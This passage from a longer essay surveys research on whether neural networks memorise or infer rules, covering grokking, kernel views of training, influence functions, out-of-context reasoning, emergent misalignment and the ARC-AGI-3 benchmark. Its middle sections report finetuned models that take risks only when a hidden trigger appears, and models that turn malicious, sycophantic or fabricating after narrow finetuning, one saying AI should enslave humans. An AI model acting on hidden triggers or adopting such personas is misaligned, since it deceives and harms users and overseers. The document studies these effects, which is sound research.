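The network changes gradually before its performance suddenly improves. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During circuit formation, the parts that do the trigonometry grow, but the network still answers unseen pairs badly because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, leftovers from memorisation interfere with them. Performance jumps only when training removes these leftovers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in these experiments, helps explain their removal. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*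 (2023) treats training as a competition between the parts of the network that memorise and the parts that do the trigonometry. The memorising parts have to store more for every additional pair, while the trigonometric parts do not.

Networks do not always find this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other algorithms appear in networks without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that generates images, so more than one design can learn the method.

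Multiplication on a clock puzzled researchers for longer. Networks learned it, but the tidy frequencies seemed to be missing, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the way researchers had looked for them. On a seven-hour clock, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and take the fifth power of 3, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock.) The networks reduce multiplication to addition in this way, and the frequencies reappear when researchers order the numbers by exponent. Failing to find a rule inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

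### Rules and exceptions in one set of weights

Unlike modular addition, much of what people learn has exceptions. An English speaker has to learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also memorize that the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when a learner can do both, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

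We can put their model in terms of favours. A player has met *n* partners and recorded *d* traits for each, as random numbers, along with whether the partner returned a favour. For a share 1 − ε of the partners, a hidden rule multiplies each trait by its own fixed weight, and the partner returns the favour if the sum is positive. A coin toss decides for the remaining share, ε. The player knows neither the weights nor which partners are the exceptions.

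The player is then tested on recalling what each exceptional partner did and on using the rule to predict what new partners will do. Guessing gives an error of 50 per cent on both tests. During training, the exceptions look the same as mistakes in the records. Half the coin tosses agree with the rule by luck, so a share ε/2 of the answers the player sees contradict it. A statistician would usually want to ignore such errors, but the player has to remember them as well as learn the rule.

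The perceptron, the simplest learner that Farné and colleagues considered, has one weight per trait, just as the hidden rule does. It can't pass both tests, because if it found the hidden weights exactly, it would be right about every new partner but wrong about half the exceptions. With almost no regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, the perceptron recalls as many exceptions as it can. With a moderate penalty, it does best on new partners.

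Kernel regression has capacity to spare. It keeps one weight for each partner it has met, and its answer about a new partner *x* is a weighted sum of comparisons with the old ones:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*)

The kernel, *K*, measures how similar two partners are. This learner is equivalent to an infinitely wide network that trains only its last layer and keeps the random weights of its first layer fixed. Finite-width versions also improve on both tests as they get wider, but they recall every exception only if they are wide enough.

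The choice of kernel matters because it divides the capacity between the two jobs. A simple example is

*K* = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two lists of traits. It is 1 when we compare a partner with themselves and close to 0 for two different partners. With 3,000 traits, two different partners typically overlap by about 0.018 in one direction or the other, and the square of that is about 0.0003. The second term is therefore negligible unless the player has met this very partner before, so it can hold a correction for one person with hardly any effect on the rest. The first term is also small for any one pair, but over thousands of partners its contributions add up to the rule.

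Any kernel with some of the second term recalls every exception if the penalty is close to zero. For the version that minimises squared errors, Farné and colleagues derived the balance at which this costs nothing in accuracy on new partners:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The ratio is about 1.03 when one partner in ten is an exception and 0.44 when half are. If the first term is stronger than this, the learner needs a larger penalty to best predict new partners, which makes it forget some exceptions. If the first term is weaker, the learner remembers all the exceptions but learns the rule less well. The best kernel therefore depends on how many exceptions there are, which the learner isn't given.

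When one partner in ten is an exception and there are about 2.2 partners per trait, no method can get the error on new partners below 20.1 per cent. Kernel regression with the right balance reaches 20.8 per cent while recalling every exception. It falls further behind the theoretical optimum as the data grow, because it eventually needs four times as many partners to halve its error, while the optimum needs twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can keep up with the optimum and also recall the exceptions.

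Farné and colleagues then tried the same idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the exceptions were cars with random labels. Kernel regression again showed a trade-off between learning the rule and memorizing the exceptions. Trained networks did better. This comparison used 6,144 photographs, including 1,228 cars. The researchers trained each network, froze all of it except the last step, and refitted that step with different penalties. A two-layer network with random, untrained features gave the wrong label to a substantial share of the cars when the penalty was the best one for new cats and dogs. Training the features improved results on both the animals and the cars. A trained four-layer network still reproduced every car's label at the best penalty for new animals.

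This experiment does not show that the extra layers made the difference, or how training produces such features. Its task was also easier in one respect than the mathematical model's, because all the exceptions were cars, which the network could distinguish from the cats and dogs covered by the rule. In the model, an exceptional partner looks like any other partner.

Exceptions can also interfere with learning a rule. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* studies rankings that contain an exception. In an ordinary ranking, if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C. Kernel regression can learn both the order and the exception, but its success depends much more on how it represents the items than it would without the exception. Language models fine-tuned on such rankings followed the general order and also made the systematic mistakes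 the theory predicts.

### False sums and rote facts

A network that has learned a rule and some exceptions to it might ignore the rule whenever it recognises an exception. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* by teaching small transformers to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5 per cent of which had false answers. One example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a false answer differed from the matching digit of the true one, so the network could not produce it by adding. A table of the examples would cover only one in 400 of the 16 million possible problems.

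The network learned the rule first. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the true answer to nearly all the problems with false labels, although it had never seen those answers. It began to replace the true answers with the false ones only after step 5,000. By the end, it reproduced almost all the false sums and still added new numbers almost perfectly. This order is the reverse of that seen in grokking, and Du and colleagues do not claim that either order is universal.

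They also examined how the trained network computed the first digit of its false answers. In the third of its four layers, the true digit ranked first for about half of these problems and the false digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, the false digit ranked first nearly every time. The network was still doing the addition, but a late adjustment changed the result.

In a second task, networks answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Reasoning to the answer requires identifying the mentor first, a step a network could in principle skip when repeating a memorised false answer. But when the researchers erased signs of the mentor from the network's internal state, it also became worse at recalling false answers. So recalling even an arbitrary item can depend on the computations used to apply the rule. These networks were small and had few false labels in their training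 data, and Du and colleagues expect the rule to break down if the share of false labels becomes large enough.

Rote learning can even help models answer more flexibly later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) made language models memorise invented facts, each written as two names joined by a meaningless symbol, such as "Gene Finley" and "Cody Ross". They then briefly trained the models on questions like "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", with Cody Ross as the answer. After this, the models could name the mothers of other people on the memorised list, even when the question was reworded or asked in German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese.

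Models handled other wordings better when they had memorised the facts more thoroughly. In one test, a model went through 100 facts about authors three times, then once through 50 of them with a single meaningful wording. Its accuracy on other wordings was 35 per cent. With 20 passes through the original list instead of three, accuracy was 98 per cent. With only one fact in the second stage, repeated eight times, accuracy still reached 76 per cent.

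The models here generalised the meaning of a symbol. They could not have inferred the name of Angela Becker's mother from facts about Gene Finley's family, so they must have retrieved it from the first stage. They had also learned what a mother is in their earlier training. Wu and colleagues therefore show that a general rule can govern how a model retrieves stored facts, which is different from inferring a new principle from those facts.

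### Does a network only compare new cases with old ones?

Pedro Domingos has given a general argument that learning of this kind is retrieval, however clever it looks. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from what happens to a new query, *x*, while the network trains on other things. At each step, every training example *xᵢ* pulls the weights towards values that would reduce its own error. The pull also shifts the answer to *x*, and the shift is large if the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Adding up the shifts over the whole of training gives

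*y*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *aᵢ* *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*), with *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*) = ∫ ∇*y*(*x*) · ∇*y*(*xᵢ*) d*t*

Here *b* is the network's answer before training, and *aᵢ* is, roughly, the average correction for example *i*. The gradient ∇*y*(*x*) lists how much the answer to *x* would change with each weight. *K* multiplies the two gradients together and adds up the results along the path the weights took during training.

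Apart from *b*, this is the formula for kernel regression. Domingos concludes that the weights are in effect a superposition of the training examples, and that the network answers by matching the query against all of them at once. He thinks this explains why networks sometimes replay whole training examples and often fail on queries far from the training data. He also doubts the view, held by most of his colleagues, that networks discover new ways of representing the world.

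Domingos's result is exact only for infinitely small training steps. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extends it to steps of ordinary size, with an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. Domingos notes that *aᵢ* and *b* depend on the query, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret, so they rewrote the formula to make each example's weight the same for every query. In their version, however, the similarity measure changes throughout training.

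A more important objection is that a comparison with examples can itself embody a rule. Suppose a learner has to predict how many points each of two cooperators earns in the donation game, at 2 points a round. It multiplies the number of rounds by a single weight, which starts at 0. Its only examples are that one round earns 2 points and two rounds earn 4. Gradient descent on the squared error brings the weight to 2. By Domingos's formula, its prediction for 1,000 rounds is the sum of two comparisons, one with each example. The first contributes 400 points and the second 1,600. The total of 2,000 is right, even though 1,000 is far from one or two. The prediction is a weighted comparison with the examples, and the learner also makes it by multiplying by two.

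*Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) proves a more general version of this equivalence, in which a kernel model and a linear model give the same answers throughout training. The kernel regression that Farné and colleagues studied also learned its hidden rule entirely through comparisons with past partners.

Much therefore depends on how the kernel measures similarity. In clock arithmetic, a kernel could be defined so that two problems are similar only if they have the same sum. A new problem would then get the answer of an old one with the same sum. Finding that old problem requires adding, even though the process looks like retrieval. Domingos's kernel depends on the network's design and its path through training, so it can include such computation. He notes that two inputs can be similar even when they are far apart, like the peaks of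 a wave.

The argument also doesn't help distinguish retrieval from inference, because it applies to every model trained by gradient descent, whether the model learns a rule or stores a list. It is unsurprising that each training example contributed to the answer, since the same is true of any conclusion drawn from experience.

The warning about distant queries is more convincing. Courtois and colleagues trained networks on tasks of increasing difficulty. The networks solved the simplest task perfectly, but on harder ones, such as recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on examples too different from the training data. We cannot use the formula to predict which tasks networks will fail on in this way, so we still have to test them.

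### Which documents influence an answer

For a language model, one can also ask which training documents mattered for a particular answer. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes, but this is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the existing model:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f* · **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

∇*L*(*x*) describes how training on the document would push the weights, and ∇*f* describes how the log-probability of the model's answer changes with the weights. **H** describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. Like Domingos's kernel, the formula is at its core a comparison of two gradients.

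Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was which mountain is the world's tallest. The reasoning questions required two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent, to see whether they contained the answer.

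| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

The collection contained some answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of other documents found the answer to at least one step, but those documents had little influence.

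The influential documents for reasoning questions mostly showed how to do the task. For questions about slopes, code or mathematics explaining the method appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly lacked this overlap. To check whether superficial resemblance between questions could explain the overlap, Ruis and colleagues tested similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, and the overlap mostly disappeared. Individual documents also tended to have less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones.

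The main weakness is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were plainly relevant and because models would hardly need rare documents for sums with small numbers. The method also leaves out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and it treats attention as fixed. The tasks were easy, with the models getting at least 80 per cent right, so the results may not extend to harder reasoning or to questions about conduct.

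These results do not rule out retrieval in other cases. Ruis and colleagues accept that a model can memorise a test question that occurs often enough in its training data. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reports that when researchers alter a familiar brainteaser to make its solution much simpler, models often give the answer to the original. Models could easily make the same mistake with a famous game such as the prisoner's dilemma. However, this kind of memorisation may not affect a model's answers to less familiar problems.

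*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* takes influence studies as evidence that models infer general procedures, but for slope calculations this goes beyond what Ruis and colleagues found. The influential documents included the slope formula itself, so the models may have learned the procedure from people who stated it and then applied it to new numbers. This is more than looking up an answer, but it resembles McCarthy's advice taker, which drew conclusions from premises people supplied. A model that recommends cooperation under payoffs it has never seen may likewise be applying a principle stated in hundreds of books it was trained on. To show that a model can also infer a principle, researchers need one that its training documents jointly imply but none of them states.

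## How models infer rules that nobody has stated to them

Some researchers write the training documents themselves and leave a rule out, so that the model cannot look it up. Others train a model on one narrow behavior and check whether its other behavior changes, or have a model play a game without instructions.

### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, which means they trained it further on a small, special set of examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a meaningless name, such as "City 50337". In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. Every point on a large circle around Sydney is that far away, but the distances to two more cities usually leave only one possible point, in this case Paris.

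The researchers used five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They left out known cities within 2,000 km of a hidden one, since a short distance would nearly reveal its location. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. The dataset had 25,225 examples, 5,045 for each city, and the model trained on each example once.

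Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there, without showing it any distances. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten finetuned models. When the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food a probability of 57 per cent.

This is out-of-context inference, in which a model infers something during training that many documents imply only when taken together, and uses it later without seeing them. A hidden value *z* (here, the identity of the city) determines both the training documents and the test questions. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can do well on them only if it has learned *z*. Berglund and colleagues had earlier trained models on stated facts, such as that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and found that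 the models then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. In *Connecting the Dots*, no document stated the hidden fact, and the models had to put it into words themselves and use it to answer other kinds of questions.

The coin task shows most clearly that the model has to combine observations. One coin came up heads 70 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. A single flip is compatible with both, and telling them apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were poor at stating the exact figure, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70 per cent coin. From this difference alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

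In another task, each example gave one input and output of one of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions. For instance, one example showed a function turning 19 into 6. The finetuned models could often write the function's definition (divide by three and round down) and work out the input from the output, although no example had included either task. They also succeeded with unusual functions such as *x* + 883, which they are unlikely to have seen as a stock example.

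A model that often gives the answer "*x* + 14" will sometimes be right by chance. Treutlein and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model gave that answer when they asked about the other functions. This rate, the shuffled baseline, would average one in 19 if the model always answered with one of the 19 definitions. The models beat their baselines on all five tasks, but often not by much. They did poorly on functions that both multiplied and added. When two functions generated the examples and neither had a name, the models seldom identified the pair. They also estimated distances from the hidden city less accurately for nearby cities than for distant ones, even though they could often name the hidden city.

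The researchers tested whether the finetuned models had only memorised the examples and worked out the answer when asked. They put up to 200 examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 without finetuning and asked it the same questions. It essentially failed on the cities and the coins, and did worse than the finetuned models on the other tasks. A model that can't work out the answer with the examples in its prompt is unlikely to do so by silently recalling them, so the finetuned models had probably drawn the conclusion during training. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the finetuned models had seen thousands of relevant examples and the researchers did not let the prompted model reason in writing. But increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

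Models can also infer unstated facts about the documents they are trained on, such as which source is reliable. When the training material confirms one source and contradicts another, models start to learn more from the confirmed source, although nobody has labelled it as reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains this as abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that best accounts for the data.

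### What the finetuning changes inside the model

Inside a transformer, each word has a state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that finetuning often changes these updates in a simple way that is much the same whatever the text.

Wang and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by attaching a small set of extra weights to a single layer. They then examined what these weights added to the model's internal state at each word. The additions almost always pointed along the same line, whether the text was a training question or a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. Researchers call a fixed addition like this a steering vector. When the team trained only a steering vector, the model did at least as well on three of the four tasks as it had with the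 extra weights.

One of these tasks came from Betley and colleagues, who trained models to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option without telling them which was which. The models could then describe themselves as risky or cautious. In Gemma, the words closest to the "safe" vector included "cautious", "lowering", "clarinet" and several words for "reduce" in other languages.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a concept of caution, or of Tokyo, and that finetuning steers it toward that concept. This would explain how a model finetuned on a few thousand distances can answer a question about food, since it learned about the food long before. But the vector that makes a code name behave like London has little in common with the difference between the model's states for "London" and for the code name. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors.

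When the researchers spread the extra weights over all the layers, the model hardly passed the tests on functions and cities. In the fourth task, they trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It did so almost perfectly on new prompts but could not report that it had a trigger, so a model can follow a rule it has inferred without being able to state it.

In Bayesian terms, the earlier training supplies the hypotheses and the finetuning picks one. This is still inference from experience, since distances to Tokyo would have led the same model to a different answer, but it is a modest kind because Paris was already one of the hypotheses. Inferring the function *x* + 883 goes a little further, since the model probably had to construct it from parts it knew.

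In an equivalent experiment on cooperation, researchers would scatter thousands of single rounds of an invented game across the training documents, then ask the model how people should play it. If the model answered "cooperate with those who cooperate", it would have inferred that this policy suits the game, but it would probably have learned the policy itself from earlier training data.

### From narrow training to a broad change of character

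Models can draw conclusions from finetuning that go far beyond the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for code and receives code with security holes, without any warning. The finetuned model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were malicious. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

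In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security. This model did not become malicious, so the code alone could not explain the first model's malice. The result also depended on what the exchange implied about whoever was writing the answers, since somebody who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code probably means harm.

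Harmless-looking examples can also change a model broadly. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One version had right-leaning answers and another left-leaning ones, all in dry academic prose and defensible on the facts. The right-leaning version moved the model to the right on most of the other subjects they tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning version moved it to the left. Some of the change extended to questions about holidays and food. The model's answers to control questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

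Graham and colleagues also asked the model questions that pushed it towards extreme views. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0, for no extreme content, to 1, the maximum.

| Training | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Training on right-leaning economics raised the score on hard-left questions as much as on hard-right ones, so these figures must partly measure a greater readiness to go along with extreme prompts rather than an ideology. The evidence for a shift in a particular political direction comes from the broader comparison across subjects, which Graham and colleagues confirmed with multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. On open questions that don't invite extreme views, such as "What do you think about [group]?", the model trained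 on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that what spreads in such cases is character. They generated answers to users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance in an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character. They then finetuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on one subject at a time. The models showed the same character on the other subjects, though evil carried over more weakly than sycophancy and fabrication. Finetuning on merely incorrect advice produced almost no malice. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test, whereas finetuning on the evil character barely changed them.

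This shows that a trait can spread without damaging what a model knows. It is weaker evidence about the cause of emergent misalignment, because every training answer already showed the trait. It is less surprising for a model to become malicious after training on malicious health advice than after training on faulty code. Graham and colleagues cite other researchers who did produce emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, so the near-zero result for incorrect advice may depend on the data and models that Su and colleagues used.

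### Inferring a principle or choosing a character

A model that generalises from economics to criminal justice might have inferred a political principle, such as that the state should interfere as little as possible, and applied it. Or it might have identified the sort of person who writes such answers and continued to answer as that person would. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

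The tone of the training text strongly affects what a model learns from it. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's usual friendly style, keeping the content the same, the shift weakened. They also finetuned a model on food safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine, which describes food as "pure" or "compromised". The advice was accurate, so there was no false principle to infer from its content. Yet the model's average score for pushing back when users expressed dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

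The shifts also follow associations between opinions that no principle connects. Answers that praised country music in the voice of a conservative, working-class American made the model more right-wing on other subjects. Answers by a snobbish lover of classical music had a less consistent effect, and moved the model to the left on the environment. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the character, since a snobbish music professor doesn't have predictable right-wing opinions.

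The original model already contains these associations. When the researchers put five of the training examples into its prompt, its answers moved in the same direction as the finetuned model's, but much less. Other studies have found features inside finetuned models that correspond to personas and help cause emergent misalignment.

The model still has to work out, without being told, which character fits all the examples, as the experiment with the security class shows. Betley and colleagues later finetuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Although no example mentioned a date, the model inferred the period from the names and then drew on what it had already learned about that time.

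These models also generalise differently from the child in the village, who heard only about cheated neighbours and settled on the narrow rule. Finetuning does not seem to follow the size principle, by which two hundred examples that are all about economics should overwhelmingly favour a rule that applies only to economics. According to Graham and colleagues, Soligo and others (2026) found that a broad change of persona is an easier solution for the network than a change confined to the subject of the examples.

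For cooperation, this means a model could learn to deal fairly in one trade and then do so everywhere else, only because honest traders in its training text are honest in other matters too. It would not have worked out that fair dealing is beneficial. It might even keep dealing fairly where doing so isn't beneficial, just as the two-line tit-for-tat program keeps cooperating when the cost rises to 4.

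### Games without instructions

All these models learned from examples that people had selected. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a benchmark in which the system has to gather its own evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

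The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and may bounce off one another. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it.

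Twenty-five games are public and the other 110 are private. To show why scores on the public games prove little, the Foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves. The program only retrieves stored moves, so it would be useless on a private game.

Training can also prepare a model for a benchmark without including the benchmark's questions. The earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles with a few solved examples each. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoned about one of them, it referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is the benchmark's usual code, though the prompt had not mentioned it. The Foundation concludes that similar puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It believes that developers, perhaps unintentionally, had covered the range of possible puzzles so densely that models hardly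 needed to adapt to a new one, so it made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the public ones.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores

(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 115 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit for each, or 10 per cent for the game.

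The next table gives the best private-game scores in the setup the Foundation uses to compare commercial models on equal terms. Some models have scored much higher in other setups. The December figure comes from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
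| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March score sounds worse than it is. (The best score in the first version of the paper was even lower, at 0.37 per cent.) The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human. A model that always completed only the first of five levels, just within this limit, would score 0.27 per cent.

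Some of the early failures came from faulty inference. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on the Foundation's analysis of 160 games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never realised that reproducing a picture in the corner required lining up the container before dipping it. In other games, the models recalled something similar, which got in the way of inferring the rules. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combining keys might be Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves acting on that guess.

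The games' visual display may also have lowered the models' scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public ARC games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the private games, completed every level of all five without being told the rules. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial parts exactly, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Even so, the result suggests that in March some models could already infer unstated rules that did not depend on a picture.

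The later gains are also open to doubt. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 score with its results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor. On one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle rather than inferred the rules from playing. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

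GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain by recognition alone. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. Training on many similar games could have taught it to explore efficiently, but it still had to learn the rules of a particular private game mostly by playing it. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, ARC Prize also warned that these are closed environments and that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

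### What the harness contributes

A harness is the software that sends each picture of the game to the model, returns the model's moves to the game and controls how much of its earlier work the model sees again. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its internal reasoning, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Faisal reports similar gaps for later models, such as 49.8 and 97.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

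The adapter contains no information about the games, so it can't supply their rules, but it can keep the model from losing a conclusion it has already reached. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning, Sol completed all six levels of the paint game that Opus 4.7 had failed to complete. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol's overall score rose to 38.3 per cent. The tripling in OpenAI's title fits a starting score of 13.3 per cent, which Sol had achieved on the public games, so the new score is probably also from those games and not comparable with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent on the private ones.

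Other harnesses contain human strategy. In the Foundation's early tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one game without a harness, and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had designed by hand around a few public games. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. Where such a harness helps, the people who wrote it have done much of the inference. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, makes the same distinction. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, but no harness that contains knowledge about the benchmark.

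*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes Schema, a harness by Zeng, Wang and colleagues that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and revise it when a prediction fails. This case is harder to classify, because the model has to find the rules itself but people have supplied the method for finding them. The 99 per cent score is the developers' own figure for the public games. To reach it, they used a stronger model to retry every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

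### Whether text can replace first-hand experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is approaching its limits. A system that imitates people can become competent at what people already do, but its data doesn't contain new theorems or scientific discoveries. In their example, a system trained to imitate human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one theory to the next by making predictions and seeing them fail, which a system that never acts in the world cannot do. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the consequences.

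"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs. This supports the paper's claim that experience can go far beyond the human record, but it also shows that the human record is a useful starting point.

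Several replies to Sutton build on that second point. After interviewing Sutton in 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, because a model trained on a wide range of text has a much better starting point for trial and error. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has prepared its brain, and he sees training on text as a crude substitute for that preparation.

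The experiments above weaken the strongest version of Silver and Sutton's claim, that a system that learns from records can only repeat what people have concluded. The model that identified City 50337 reached a conclusion that nobody had written down, but Treutlein and colleagues had picked thousands of relevant distances for it. A player in an ARC game has to decide for itself which action will be informative. GPT-5.5 could have tested in a few moves whether its game was Breakout, which it could not have learned from any text.

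Astra's developers trained it on text and then by reinforcement learning, so its success is evidence for combining the two and does not settle the dispute. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, so it loses whatever it infers about a game unless the harness saves it. Silver and Sutton, by contrast, want systems that keep learning for years.

They also want rewards to come from an action's consequences rather than from someone's prior opinion of it. They compare asking an expert whether a cake recipe looks good with asking people who have eaten the cake. In the donation game, a player's points are a reward of this kind. Whether those points are enough to teach the player to cooperate depends on how its partner responds, and the player can't learn that from a book when the partner is new.

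## How reward teaches a self-interested learner to cooperate

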